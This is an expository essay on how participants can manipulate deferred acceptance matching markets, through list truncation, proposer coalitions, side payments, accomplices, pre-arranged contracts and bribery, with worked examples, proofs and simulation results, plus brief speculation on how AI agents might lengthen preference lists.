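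The theorem says little about a market of any particular size. If all receivers are equally popular, Immorlica and Mahdian show that the expected number with more than one stable partner is at most

$$e^{k+1} + k^2.$$

For lists of five names, this is about 430, which would be a small share of a market the size of the residency match. For lists of fifteen, it is about 8.9 million, far more than the number of posts. The reassuring figures for real list lengths come from the simulations and the residency data.

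Kojima and Pathak extended the theorem to receivers with several places. They assume that applicants draw their preferences independently, that applicants' lists stay short, that no college has more than a fixed number of places, that applicants don't outnumber colleges by more than a fixed ratio, and that every college would accept any applicant. Under these conditions, the share of colleges that could gain by submitting false rankings, hiding places, or both falls to zero, even if each college knows everyone's preferences. The main theorem covers only one college lying at a time, but Kojima and Pathak also give conditions under which coalitions of colleges have little to gain.

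A low average can hide a few receivers with much better prospects. In one of their examples, two popular colleges each have a one-in-three chance of being any student's first choice. Each college's top choice is a student who may prefer the other college. However many unpopular colleges are added, there is a 1/36 probability that those two students' preferences recreate the conflict between d1, d2, h1 and h2, and either college could then gain by truncating. The example disproved a claim by Immorlica and Mahdian that honesty is always close to an equilibrium in large markets of this kind.

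Kojima and Pathak show that honesty is close to an equilibrium if the market also has enough fairly popular colleges with places to spare, because these stop most chains of rejections. An operator should therefore look separately at the most popular hospitals, which are also few enough to form a coalition easily.

School choice data show a similar pattern to the residency data. Kojima and Pathak report that in Boston's first two years of deferred acceptance, the two extreme stable matchings were identical for elementary schools and differed for at most three pupils in middle schools. Over 90 percent of the elementary pupils had ranked five schools or fewer.

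### Why unequal numbers matter

Long preference lists create room for manipulation mainly when the two sides are almost exactly the same size. In *Unbalanced Random Matching Markets*, Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) studied one-to-one markets in which everyone ranks everyone on the other side at random. As the market grows, the share of participants with more than one stable partner approaches one if the two sides are equal in number, but zero if either side has even one extra participant.

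They explain this by comparing it with an ordinary market. Suppose 100 sellers each have one item that is worthless to them, and 100 buyers each value an item at one dollar. Any price between zero and one dollar will clear the market. If one more seller joins, the price falls to zero, because a seller left without a buyer would accept any price. In a matching market, an unmatched participant is a fallback for only a few people on the other side. But those few can now hold out for better partners, which changes the options of the next few, and the effect spreads through the market.

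The shorter side does well whichever side proposes. With 1,000 participants on one side and 1,001 on the other, those on the shorter side get about their 7th choice on average, and those on the longer side get about their 145th. With 1,000 on each side, participants on either side get about their 7th choice on average in that side's best stable matching and about their 145th in its worst.

The residency match has far more applicants than positions, so if the theorem carries over, hospitals already get nearly the best that any stable matching could give them. The theorem assumes random preferences and one place per hospital, but Ashlagi and colleagues also simulated markets with different list lengths and with preferences that partly agreed. In all of these markets, few participants had more than one stable partner when the two sides were unequal in size. Agreement in preferences also tends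 to reduce the number of stable partners. For example, if all the doctors rank the hospitals in the same order, there is only one stable matching.

Collusion is most worrying in markets with long preference lists, equal numbers on both sides and little agreement about who is best. In such a market, a few liars may be enough to change the outcome for everyone, so a coalition of receivers might not have to recruit most of its side. Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2020), in *Accomplice Manipulation of the Deferred Acceptance Algorithm*, describe Kupfer's result that, with random preferences, a single receiver lying as well as it can brings receivers' average ranking of their partners close to what it would be in their best stable matching. Ndiaye and colleagues then studied how many receivers must lie, each acting independently, to reach that matching exactly. In the three-doctor market one is enough,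 since h1's lie also gets h2 its first choice.

How much the liars would gain depends on how much they value a better-ranked partner. Ashlagi and colleagues compare two studies of large balanced markets that reached opposite conclusions. Coles and Shorrer assumed that each step down the list lowers a receiver's payoff by the same amount, and found that receivers gain by truncating their lists. Lee assumed that payoffs stay within fixed limits as the market grows, and found that most participants can't gain by lying. Moving from the 145th-ranked partner to the 7th out of 1,000 is a large gain under the first assumption, but may be a small one under the second because both partners are in the top 15 percent.

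### What a liar has to know

All these counts assume that a lying hospital knows where to cut its list. If a hospital with one post cuts its list short enough to remove its best stable partner, the post goes unfilled. A hospital with only one stable partner therefore loses that partner if it cuts even one name too many.

Suppose a hospital with one post knows which doctor an honest list would bring, and values that doctor at $a$. It is considering a list that stops just above that doctor. With probability $q$ it has a better stable partner, worth $b$, and gets that partner. Otherwise the post stays empty, which is worth $u$. Truncating pays on average only if

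$$q\,b + (1-q)\,u > a, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{a-u}{b-u}.$$

If the honest match is worth 80, the better one 100 and an empty post nothing, the hospital must be more than 80 percent sure of getting the better match to justify risking an empty post. If it can fill the post after the match with someone worth 50, it must still be more than 60 percent sure.

If 1 percent of hospitals could gain from truncating, about the highest share in the truncation experiments, and an empty post is worth nothing, a hospital that knows nothing else about its position would expect a payoff of 1 from truncating and 80 from honesty. To be 80 percent confident that it could gain, it would need a test that caught every real opportunity and wrongly flagged no more than about one in 400 of the hospitals with nothing to gain, or an even lower share if the test missed some opportunities.

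### Whether AI agents would change the estimate

Agents could reduce the effort and expense of applying and ranking. Lists are short partly because interviews take time and money and people have to learn about each option. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* (2026) describes an experiment by Manning, Rusak and Horton in which people wrote a few paragraphs about the job they wanted and then ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the number of options grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, while a language model using what they had written could assess an extra option at almost no cost.

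This might lead to longer lists in a clearinghouse, but that is a conjecture. A residency programme would still have to interview the extra applicants, and some systems limit the number of names. New York allowed twelve when it introduced deferred acceptance for its high schools, although about three quarters of pupils ranked fewer. If lists did grow, the large-market theorems would give less assurance against manipulation. Kojima and Pathak's result still holds for longer lists only if their length grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of colleges, so it would not cover agents that ranked a fixed share of the colleges, such as a tenth. Unequal numbers of participants on the two sides would still limit the gains, and so would similar rankings by agents that relied on the same model or data. Nobody has measured either effect in a market that uses AI agents.

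Making it easier to apply could also reduce the number of useful contacts. Strange Loop Canon simulated a marketplace in which customers' agents sent messages to contractors. When every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests, the response rate fell from 48 percent to 2 percent, and net welfare fell by 88 percent. Contractors thus sent 10 replies to every 500 requests, compared with 48 replies to every 100 before. The simulation measured congestion in a market where customers find their own contractors, and did not include deferred acceptance or false lists. If something similar happened before a residency match, applicants could send more applications and still have fewer programmes to rank.

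The residency experiments and Kojima and Pathak's main theorem both assume that the liar already knows everything it needs, so better knowledge of other people's preferences would not increase the number of receivers that can gain in either. It would help receivers find the opportunities that exist and avoid losing a partner by mistake. Pooled data is therefore more useful to liars than a better guess by any one agent.

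The usefulness of pooling preference lists depends on how much of the market the pool covers. To foresee the chain that its truncation would start, h1 needs the lists of d1, h2 and d2. If one company's agents acted for a random half of the market and shared what they knew, they would have all three lists one time in eight. If they acted for nine tenths of the market, they would have all three 73 percent of the time, but for a chain that depended on ten lists, they would have all ten only 35 percent of the time. They might guess some of the missing preferences from public information or past behaviour.

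## Testing the proposing side: coalitions and side payments

Pooled lists would be useful to proposers as well as receivers. A proposer acting alone cannot gain by lying, but several who know one another's lists might gain by changing them together.

### What a coalition of proposers cannot do

A coalition of proposers cannot lie in a way that gets every member a better partner, as Dubins and Freedman proved in *Machiavelli and the Gale-Shapley Algorithm* (1981). To put it exactly, let $S$ be a coalition of proposers with true preferences $P_S$. For any false lists $L_S$ from the coalition, and any lists $L_{-S}$ from everyone else, at least one member $i$ of $S$ has

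$$\varphi_i(P_S, L_{-S}) \succeq_i \varphi_i(L_S, L_{-S}).$$

When a coalition of proposers submits false lists, at least one member does no better than if the whole coalition had been honest. Economists call this property weak group strategy-proofness. *Note Two Sided Matching Theory* (2025) gives this result for every matching that is stable for the false lists, so choosing a different stable matching would not help the coalition.

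A short proof uses the blocking lemma, which Gale and Sotomayor proved in 1985 and which Echenique, Immorlica and Vazirani explain in *Two-Sided Markets*. The lemma compares the honest outcome with any other matching that gives nobody an unacceptable partner. If any proposers prefer the other matching, then it has a blocking pair made up of a proposer who does not prefer it and a receiver matched with one who does.

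The theorem follows. Suppose a coalition lies and every member gains. The proposer in the blocking pair does not gain, so that proposer is outside the coalition and submitted a true list, as did the receiver. The two would therefore also block the matching under the submitted lists, but deferred acceptance never produces a matching with such a pair.

To prove the lemma, suppose first that a gainer g takes a receiver r from a proposer p who is not a gainer. Since g prefers r to the partner it ends up with in the honest run, g must have made r an offer in that run and been rejected. Since r ended up with p instead, r prefers p to g. And p, who has lost r without gaining, prefers r to its outcome in the new matching. So p and r block the new matching.

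The other possibility is that the gainers only exchange receivers among themselves. In an honest run with one offer at a time, let r be the final partner of the last gainer to settle. In the new matching, r is paired with a different gainer, g, who prefers r to g's partner in the honest run. So r must have rejected g earlier in that run, and when the last gainer arrived, r was holding a proposer p whom it prefers to g, and rejected p. Every gainer had settled by then but p had not, so p is not a gainer. Therefore p prefers r to anyone p gets in either matching, and p and r block the new matching.

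In outline, Dubins and Freedman's own proof compares applications. With equal numbers of students and universities, the procedure stops only when every university has received an application. If every liar ended up at a better university than they would get by being honest, the liars would make too few applications for every university to receive one.

The theorem also covers receivers with several places, because Dubins and Freedman could treat each place as a separate university with the same ranking. This works when the procedure fills places from a ranking of individuals, but it can fail when receivers choose among whole groups. *The Blocking Lemma for a Many-to-one Matching Model* (Martínez, Massó and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with four workers, who propose, and three firms, one of which would rather hire a particular worker alone than any pair. With honest lists, two workers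 get their second choice and two get their third. If each worker listed only one well-chosen firm, all four would gain, with three getting their first choice and the fourth moving from third choice to second.

### Gale's example

Dubins and Freedman originally expected a stronger result, that one liar could do better only if another did worse. David Gale showed them that this was false with a counterexample in which three students propose to three universities with one place each.

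| Student | True preferences | University | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | U, V, W | U | B, A, C |
| B | V, U, W | V | A, C, B |
| C | V, W, U | W | any order |

Suppose everybody is honest. In the first round, A applies to U, and B and C apply to V, which holds C and rejects B. Then B applies to U, which rejects A. Next, A applies to V, which rejects C, and C ends up at W. The matching is A-V, B-U, C-W, and every student gets their second choice.

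Now suppose C submits the list W, V, U. The three students apply to three different universities, so the procedure stops immediately with the matching A-U, B-V, C-W. A and B move up to their first choices, and C still has W. Universities U and V do worse, with U falling from its first choice to its second and V from its first to its third.

A procedure is strongly group strategy-proof if no coalition can make one member better off without making another worse off. Gale's example shows that deferred acceptance lacks this property for proposers. Domaniç, Lam and Plaxton (2017), in *Group Strategyproof Pareto-Stable Marriage with Indifferences via the Generalized Assignment Game*, note that no stable procedure has it.

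Dubins and Freedman describe B and C as the coalition, but only C's list is false. It changes what A and B get without changing what C gets. Economists call a procedure non-bossy if nobody can do this. Mandal (2023) shows that ruling out some preferences in advance often doesn't make a stable procedure non-bossy. In markets with at least five participants on each side, no stable procedure is non-bossy on any set of possible preferences that meets two technical conditions.

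C might also submit this list without any agreement, because a student who thinks V is out of reach may not bother to put it first. The better outcome for A and B is therefore not evidence of collusion.

The estimates in the previous section do not limit gains of this kind. Honest proposers already get their best stable partner, so a proposer can gain only in a matching that is unstable for the true preferences. Counting stable partners misses such gains. Gale's market, for example, has only one stable matching, because U and V both get their first choice when the students propose, so the count would suggest that there was nothing to gain. The figures from the residency match cover lies by programmes and, in one test, by single applicants, so they do not estimate what applicants could gain together.

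### Who gains and who has to help

A and B gain by exchanging universities, and C makes this possible by not interfering. Huang, in *Cheating by Men in the Gale-Shapley Stable Matching Algorithm* (2006), shows how to find such opportunities in any market. He starts with the honest matching and draws an arrow from each proposer to every other proposer whose partner they would prefer to their own. If the arrows form a cycle, everyone in it would gain by taking the partner of the proposer their arrow points to. Huang calls such a group a cabal.

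The exchange needs accomplices if other proposers would upset it. An accomplice is a proposer who prefers one of the exchanged receivers to its honest partner, and whom that receiver prefers to the proposer it would get in the exchange. C is an accomplice because it prefers V to its honest partner W, and V prefers C to B. Each accomplice must rank any such receivers below its honest partner on its submitted list. Members of the cabal sometimes have to do the same.

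Moving receivers down in this way never makes a proposer worse off than under honest lists. If it did, some proposer would be the first to lose their honest partner after the lie. The rival who displaced them would not yet have lost their own honest partner, so the rival must truly prefer this receiver to that partner. The rival and the receiver would then have blocked the honest matching, which is impossible because that matching is stable.

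In one of Huang's examples, with five proposers, two accomplices submit false lists and two honest proposers move from their third choice to their first. Standard methods find all the proposers who belong to some cycle in time proportional to the number of arrows, and a scan of the lists then identifies the accomplices. Anyone who has everybody's list can therefore do this with little computation. A cycle can exist only if the proposers' rankings differ, because if they all ranked the receivers in the same order, no exchange could please everyone in it.

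Exchanges of this kind are also the only way for a proposer to gain without leaving any liar worse off. Suppose a proposer gains by taking receiver r from proposer p. By the argument in the blocking lemma, r prefers p to the new partner. If p had not gained, an honest p would block the result with r, and a lying p would be worse off. So p must also have gained, by taking another proposer's partner, and following this chain eventually leads back to the first proposer. A proposer who would be unmatched under honest lists has no partner to exchange and cannot join.

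Huang proves that the accomplices cannot all gain by taking turns, helping in one draw and benefiting in another. If a scheme chooses false lists at random and never leaves a liar worse off, at least one liar has no chance of gaining.

The second half of the blocking lemma's proof can be adapted to show this. Among the proposers who gain in at least one draw, the last to settle in the honest run displaced a proposer who gains in no draw. The displaced proposer would block one of the planned exchanges, so they have to lie for that exchange to work.

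The theorem still allows almost everybody to gain. The following example adds students D and E and universities X and Y to Gale's market and changes or extends the preferences as follows, with anyone not listed ranked lower.

| Participant | Start of true preferences |
|---|---|
| Student C | V, X, W |
| Student D | W, X |
| Student E | W, Y |
| University W | C, E, D |
| University X | D, C |

With honest lists, A and B again get V and U, while C, D and E get W, X and Y. Suppose C moves V to the bottom of its list and E puts Y first. The five students' first applications now go to five different universities. A, B and D get their first choices, C gets its second choice instead of its third, and E still gets Y. C's change helps A and B, and E's change helps C and D, so four students gain and only E needs a reward.

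This market is also a counterexample to Huang's stronger claim that every exchange needs an accomplice who could not gain from any exchange. The exchange between A and B needs only C's help, and C can gain from an exchange with D.

Every liar can gain on average if they accept some risk. In Huang's scheme, one member, the victim, takes a worse partner so that another can have a better one, and the roles are assigned at random. Gale's original market allows such a scheme. Three times out of four, C lists W first. The rest of the time, C is honest and A lists W first, so A gets W, C keeps V and B gets U.

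| Student | Choice with honest lists | C lists W first (3 in 4) | A lists W first (1 in 4) | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 |

All three improve on average, but A sometimes gets its last choice and would refuse the scheme if that were bad enough. Such schemes are also easy to get wrong. Huang's own example has three liars in a market of five, and Huang calculates that taking turns as victim improves the average rank of their matches from 3 to 8/3. But running deferred acceptance on the printed false lists, with proposer A as the victim, gives all three their fourth choice. Huang's conditions don't account for a fourth proposer, who prevents the intended exchange.

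### What a side payment changes

Money is a simpler way to reward an accomplice. Suppose the three students in Gale's original market value the universities as follows.

| Student | Value of U | Value of V | Value of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 70 |

If C lists W first, B gets V instead of U and gains 40. B can pay C 10 for this.

| Student | Honest lists | C lists W first and B pays C 10 |
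|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 90 |
| C | 70 | 80 |

Now every member of the coalition is strictly better off. The theorem still holds for the partners they get, but it no longer rules out the coalition, because C's reward comes from outside the match. Any payment between 0 and 40 would leave both B and C better off. Roth makes the same point with an equivalent example in which a payment of one penny is enough.

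Domaniç and colleagues state that their definition of group strategy-proofness assumes no side payments within the coalition. They cite the 1990 textbook by Roth and Marilda Sotomayor for the result that no stable procedure can be group strategy-proof once such payments are possible.

In the model of *The Strategy Structure of Two-Sided Matching Markets* (Demange and Gale, 1985), money can pass between matched partners, as a salary or a price does, and the procedure sets the amounts. If the procedure chooses the stable outcome that is best for one side, no coalition on that side can lie so that all its members gain. The problem comes from payments between traders on the same side, which Demange and Gale say they have to rule out to get this result.

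Their example is an auction with one seller and two bidders, in which the price is the lower bid. Suppose the bidders value the object at 100 and 80, and the seller would accept 50. With honest bids, the first bidder pays 80. If that bidder bribes the other to bid only 50, the price falls to 50, and the two can share the saving of 30.

Payments also make it worthwhile for an accomplice to accept a worse partner. In Gale's market, C could pay A 25 to list W first. A would then get W, which is worth 20 less to A than V, and C would get V, which is worth 30 more to C than W. After the payment, each would be 5 better off. A proposer who would otherwise be unmatched might pay for a match in the same way, although without payments such a proposer could never join an exchange in which no liar is worse off.

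In general, let $v_i(\mu)$ be the money value to member $i$ of the partner they get in matching $\mu$. If $\mu$ is the honest outcome and $\mu'$ the outcome after the coalition lies, payments can make every member of $S$ better off exactly when

$$\sum_{i \in S} v_i(\mu') > \sum_{i \in S} v_i(\mu).$$

The theorem on partners guarantees only that at least one member of a coalition fails to gain, and the others can pay that member to take part if they gain enough. This assumes that members value money and partners on a common scale and that making the payments costs nothing.

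An organisation that fills several places needs no side payments, because it bears all the gains and losses itself. Roth uses this to explain why a hospital with several posts, which is like a coalition of proposers who share everything, can profit from submitting a false preference list even when hospitals propose.

### Whether the deal would hold

B may be unable to tell whether C kept their deal. C gets W either way, so C's match does not show what C did, and if lists are confidential, B can't check C's list. If B paid in advance, C could take the money and submit its true preferences. C would lose nothing by doing so if the other lists were as expected, and might get into V if they were not.

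B should therefore pay C only if B gets V. If A is honest, that happens in this market only if C steps aside. But C then has to trust B to pay after the match, when B already has what it wanted. A later section covers whether AI agents can enforce such payments.

B may also pay for a match it would have gotten anyway. If V actually prefers B to both A and C, B would get V even with honest lists, but would still owe any payment that depended only on the match.

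C bears a different risk. Suppose A lists only U. If C is honest, V holds C and rejects B, B then takes A's place at U, and A has nowhere else to apply. C keeps V, worth 100. If C has listed W first, C gets 70 from W and 10 from B, and so loses 20 by taking part. Let $q$ be the probability that honesty would get C into V, and let $t$ be the payment. If C always gets W after lying, the deal is worth taking on average only if

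$$t > q\,(100 - 70).$$

A payment of 10 is enough only if $q$ is less than one third. C may also lose W to another student if W is more popular than expected. Pooled lists would remove most of this uncertainty.

The match is also unstable. C prefers V to W, and V prefers C to B, so C and V form a blocking pair. Even after taking B's money, C has a reason to offer to join V. If V accepts and drops B, B can go to U, which prefers B to A. A can then go to V, which prefers A to C, leaving C with W. The market may therefore return to the honest matching if everyone is free to make new arrangements. But if the others have to stay where they are after the first change, C gains the place at V and B loses it. B could protect itself by delaying payment until the places are final.

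The blocking lemma shows that this difficulty is general. Suppose only proposers lie, at least one proposer gains, and nobody gets an unacceptable partner. Then some proposer who has not gained forms a blocking pair with a receiver matched with a gainer. That proposer must be one of the liars, because the result is stable for the submitted lists. Every successful coalition of proposers therefore contains someone who has a reason to break the agreement after the match, unless the payment outweighs that reason or the rules prevent them from breaking it.

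This temptation matters only if the pair can find each other. V may not know that C prefers it to W, because C's submitted list ranked W first. The operator would not notice the problem either, since a check of the submitted lists would find no blocking pairs.

Even if B and C keep their promises, A gains 40 without paying anything. B cannot exclude A, because B gets V only if A gives it up and takes U. If C demanded 50, neither A nor B would pay it alone, although together they would gain 80. Each would also have a reason to claim that the exchange was worth little and leave the other to pay. In larger cycles, more people can wait for somebody else to pay.

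People sometimes coordinate with others on their own side without an explicit agreement. *On the Importance of Relative Payoffs in Two-Sided Matching* (Haruvy, 2019) reports laboratory experiments in which small groups facing an unequal stable outcome tacitly formed coalitions on one side to protect or reject it. Haruvy concludes that the matching that deferred acceptance prescribes may not survive such coalitions. The experiments suggest that tacit coalitions can form when a few people can see what everyone stands to get. They are weaker evidence about large clearinghouses, where applicants submit confidential lists and do not know who their accomplices would be.

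V also has a reason to interfere, since the deal replaces its first choice, A, with its last, B. If V learned of the deal, it could offer C more than 10 to submit its true ranking. C would still end up at W, but V would get A back.

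## Testing for deals between a proposer and a receiver

When university V offers student C money to submit a true list, the deal is between a receiver and a proposer. If two such parties plan to match with each other, they cannot both get a better partner than honest lists would give them. A pair that could would be a blocking pair in the honest outcome, which has none. So either one of them makes a sacrifice for the other, or the proposer helps the receiver match with someone else.

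### What no mixed coalition can do

Demange, Gale and Sotomayor (1987), in *A Further Note on the Stable Matching Problem*, proved a limit for coalitions that may include members of both sides. It applies when each receiver has one place. Let $C$ be the coalition, $P$ the true preferences, and $P'$ the submitted lists after the members of $C$ have lied. Then no matching $\mu'$ that is stable for $P'$ has

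$$\mu'(i) \succ_i \mu(i) \quad\text{for every } i \in C \text{ and every } \mu \text{ stable for } P.$$

In words, the members cannot all get better partners than they have in every truly stable matching.

The blocking lemma from the previous section gives a short proof. Suppose the coalition includes a proposer and every member gains. Then the new matching has a blocking pair, p and r, where p has not gained but r's new partner, g, has. Every coalition member gains, so p is outside the coalition. Since g prefers r to g's honest partner, r must prefer its own honest partner to g. Otherwise, r and g would have blocked the honest matching. So r has lost and is also outside the coalition. Both p and r therefore submitted true lists and would block the new matching under the submitted lists, which is impossible. For a coalition of only receivers, the same argument works with the sides swapped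 and the receivers' best stable matching in place of the honest one.

The first half of this proof only compares the new matching with the honest one, so it proves the stronger result that, under deferred acceptance, a coalition whose members all do better than they would with honest lists contains only receivers. *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (Mandal, 2023) states this as a theorem. *Cheating to Get Better Roommates in a Random Stable Matching* (Huang, 2006) proves that the proposers in a mixed coalition cannot all gain even if the receivers in it merely avoid a loss.

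These theorems don't rule out a proposer who lies and gains nothing, or one who accepts a loss in return for money. They also don't cover receivers with several places, such as college c1, which lied without a partner and did better than it would have in the only stable matching.

### A proposer who lies for a receiver

Hosseini and colleagues study a receiver $r$ who asks a proposer $p$ to submit a false list $L_p$ on its behalf. The proposer is an accomplice if

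$$\varphi_r(L_p, P_{-p}) \succ_r \varphi_r(P_p, P_{-p}).$$

The accomplice's lie is called no-regret if it doesn't leave the accomplice with a worse partner. No proposer can get a better partner by lying alone, so an accomplice who tells a no-regret lie keeps the same partner. A with-regret lie may leave the accomplice with a worse one.

In one of their examples, described here with nurses proposing to hospital wards, everybody has to list everybody.

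| Nurse | True preferences | Ward | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | w3, w2, w1, w4 | w1 | n4, n3, n1, n2 |
| n2 | w1, w4, w2, w3 | w2 | n4, n3, n2, n1 |
| n3 | w2, w4, w1, w3 | w3 | n3, n1, n2, n4 |
| n4 | w2, w1, w3, w4 | w4 | n2, n1, n3, n4 |

With honest lists, n3 and n4 both apply to w2, which keeps n4, so n3 goes to w4. Nurses n1 and n2 get their first choices, w3 and w1. Ward w1 gets n2, its last choice. No other nurse applied to w1, so it cannot improve its match by reordering its list.

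Now suppose n1 moves w1 to the top of its list. Ward w1 gets offers from n1 and n2, holds n1 and rejects n2. Then n2 proposes to w4 and displaces n3, which proposes to w1 and displaces n1, which proposes to w3. Ward w1 ends up with n3, its second choice, and n1 still gets w3. Ward w4 moves from its third choice to its first, while n2 and n3 each drop one place on their own lists. The offer from n1, the accomplice, let w1 hold someone while n2 went elsewhere, just as d3's offer did for hospital h1 when it reordered its list.

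Hosseini and colleagues prove that an accomplice can do as much for the colluding receiver by moving a single receiver up its list as by any other lie, with or without regret. Reordering the names above the partner the accomplice would get by reporting honestly doesn't change the outcome, and neither does reordering the names below. Moving receivers down, as C did in Gale's example, can help other proposers but never a receiver. The best lie is therefore easy to find by trying each receiver in turn, which takes on the order of $n^3$ steps with $n$ participants on each side.

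If a no-regret accomplice only moves receivers up, the resulting matching is stable for the true preferences. Everyone else was honest, so any blocking pair would include the accomplice and a receiver it truly prefers to its partner. But that receiver is still above the partner on the accomplice's submitted list, so the pair would also block under the submitted lists, which deferred acceptance rules out. The lie therefore makes no receiver worse off and no proposer better off.

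### Whether an accomplice is worth having

Hosseini and colleagues simulated markets with random preferences and 3 to 40 participants on each side, with 1,000 markets of each size. With eight on each side, 9.99 percent of receivers could gain through a no-regret accomplice, compared with 4.18 percent who could gain by lying themselves. The first share was more than double the second at every size. Receivers who gained through an accomplice also tended to improve by more than those who gained by lying themselves.

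These figures come from markets where every list must be complete. If w1 could shorten its list, it could get n3 without help by listing only n4 and n3. More generally, a no-regret accomplice can at most get the receiver its best stable partner, and a receiver with one place can get that partner by truncating its own list. The estimates of how many receivers have more than one stable partner are therefore also upper limits on how many can gain from these deals. That share is highest in markets like the simulated ones, which have long lists and equal numbers of proposers and receivers.

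An accomplice may still be useful where short lists are allowed, because the receiver's own list stays true and an operator who checked w1's list would find nothing wrong with it. The accomplice also takes over the risk that n3 never applies. If that happens after w1 truncates its list, the ward stays empty. If it happens after n1 lies instead, w1 keeps n1, whom it prefers to n2, and n1 loses its first choice. So n1 would probably want to be paid, even though it loses nothing when the plan works. The receiver also has to know which proposer can help. This would be easiest if one AI provider served both sides, a case discussed in a later section.

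Payment matters more when the accomplice accepts a worse partner. In one example from Hosseini and colleagues with five participants on each side, a receiver gets its third choice under honest reporting, and its best stable partner is its second choice. If an accomplice ranks this receiver first, the two are matched. The receiver gets its first choice, while the accomplice drops from its true first choice to its second. The receiver could not achieve this by truncating its own list. The accomplice and its former partner now form a blocking pair, so the accomplice has a reason to return to that partner once it has been paid.

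Accomplices who are willing to accept a loss are also easier to find. In simulated markets with 40 participants on each side, the receiver gained more on average from one such proposer, picked in advance at random, than from its own best lie. If the accomplice had to keep the same partner, the receiver needed at least four candidates to choose from to do better than lying alone. The simulations don't include the payment an accomplice would demand.

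### When both of them lie, or one lies for all

In *Two for One & One for All*, Hosseini, Umar and Vaish (2022) let the receiver and a no-regret accomplice both submit false lists, again complete ones. In one example, lying together gets the receiver its first choice, although neither agent could improve the receiver's match by lying alone. Combining the lies that would be best for each to tell alone doesn't work, and can even leave the receiver worse off than if both were honest.

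The best joint lie can still be computed. The receiver needs to consider only lists that move some pair of proposers to the top. The accomplice needs to consider only its true list with its honest partner moved to the top, and versions of that list with one other receiver placed above the partner. Trying every combination takes on the order of $n^5$ steps, or $10^{15}$ for a thousand participants on each side. The resulting matching may be unstable under the true preferences. It is not known whether each liar could always do as well by moving only one name.

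Even so, the pair cannot get the receiver anyone better than its best stable partner. Suppose they could. By the blocking lemma with the sides swapped, there is a blocking pair in which the receiver has not improved on its best stable partner but the proposer's new partner has improved on its own. The lying receiver has improved, so the receiver in the blocking pair is honest. The proposer must be the accomplice, since otherwise the two would also block under the submitted lists, where the matching is stable. But the accomplice still has the partner it gets when everyone is honest, and that partner cannot have improved on its best stable partner, because the accomplice is one of its stable partners. The receiver could do better only if the accomplice accepted a loss.

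One proposer can also lie for the benefit of all the receivers. To find the best such lie, the accomplice tests each receiver separately to see whether it can move that receiver up its list without losing its own partner, and then moves up every receiver for which it can. This takes on the order of $n^3$ steps, and the resulting matching is stable for the true preferences. Helping all the receivers can require a more visible lie. In one market with five on each side, an accomplice who moves two receivers up gives all five receivers their first choice, but moving up either one alone gives only two receivers better partners. An accomplice who wants to stay close to the truth never has to move more than about half of the receivers.

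Hosseini and colleagues simulated both schemes in random markets with 4 to 20 participants on each side. A joint lie could help a given receiver in only roughly 2 percent more of the markets than a lie by either party alone, so one party can do alone most of what the two can do together. A single proposer could help the receivers as a group in roughly 10 percent more of the markets than a single receiver could. Hosseini and colleagues leave larger coalitions drawn from both sides as an open problem.

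### Deals made before the match

A proposer and a receiver can avoid the procedure by signing a contract before it starts, leaving everyone else to be matched without them. If each receiver has one place and the pair know what outcome a stable procedure would give them, they have no reason to do so. If both preferred the contract, they would be a blocking pair, and a stable matching has none.

This protection fails for receivers with several places. Sönmez proved in *Can pre-arranged matches be avoided in two-sided matching markets?* (1999) that no stable procedure is safe from such deals. In a small market that illustrates the problem, North hospital has two posts and ranks the doctors in the order Adams, Brown, Clark, Davis. South hospital has one post and ranks Clark first and Adams second. Adams prefers South to North, Clark prefers North to South, and Brown and Davis will work only at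 North. This market has two stable matchings.

| Stable matching | North gets | South gets | Without a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the doctors | Brown, Clark | Adams | Davis |
| Best for the hospitals | Adams, Brown | Clark | Davis |

If the doctors propose, the outcome is the first of these. But suppose North signs Davis early and enters the match with one post. Brown and Clark apply to North, which rejects Clark. Clark then displaces Adams at South, and Adams displaces Brown at North. North ends up with Adams and Davis instead of Brown and Clark, which is an improvement if Adams is good enough. Davis has a job instead of none, so both North and Davis gain and neither has to pay the other. Brown loses her post, and Adams and Clark each get their second choice.

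A procedure that picked the second stable matching would prevent this deal but give North a reason to make another. Suppose North has a third post, and a fifth doctor, Evans, will work only at North, which ranks Evans between Clark and Davis. The only stable matching now gives North Brown, Clark and Evans, because North has room for Clark and South is left with Adams. If North signs Evans early, the remaining market is the one in the table. The procedure then gives North Adams and Brown, so North gets Adams instead of Clark, and Evans has the same job as before. Whichever stable matching a procedure picks in the two-post market, North has a reason to sign a doctor early in one of the two markets.

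Stability rules out deals that would benefit a pair while everybody else's match stays the same. Withdrawing a post changes the other matches too, because it makes the hospital reject somebody it would otherwise have kept. A hospital that hides a post gains in the same way, except that in a deal the post is filled from the start.

In both markets, the final matching is unstable under the true preferences. North prefers Brown to Davis in the first market and Clark to Evans in the second, and only the contracts it signed stop it from switching. Models of matching usually ignore such prior commitments, as Doe (2025) points out in a thesis on markets where some participants are already bound to each other.

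Sönmez's theorem means stability alone does not remove every reason to return to the early hiring seen before the American clearinghouse. The theorem does not show how often a hospital could profit, and North needed to know everyone's rankings to see that it would profit.

### Putting a price on each change

A proposer can also pay a receiver to submit a false list. In the three-doctor market, suppose d3 pays h1 to rank d3 first. Hospital h1 then turns away both d1 and d2, as in the earlier example where it lied to help h3. As a result, d3 gets its first choice and d2 drops from its first choice to its third. Hospital h1 gets its last choice, so it would not do this without payment. Gonczarowski and Friedgut's theorem implies that when receivers lie to improve a proposer's match, at least one of those receivers always ends up worse off.

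Surveys cited in *Bribery and Control in Stable Marriage* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2020) reported bribes for admission in China, Bulgaria, Moldova and Serbia. The paper is about how hard it is to find the cheapest bribe for an outsider who can pay people on either side. The outsider pays either for each swap of two neighbouring names on a preference list or a flat price for control of the whole list. In the table below, "easy" means that the running time grows as a polynomial in the size of the market.

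| What the briber wants | Price per swap | Price per list |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen pair is together in some stable matching | Hard, even to approximate | Hard, but easy to do for at most twice the lowest cost |
| A chosen matching is stable | Easy | Easy |
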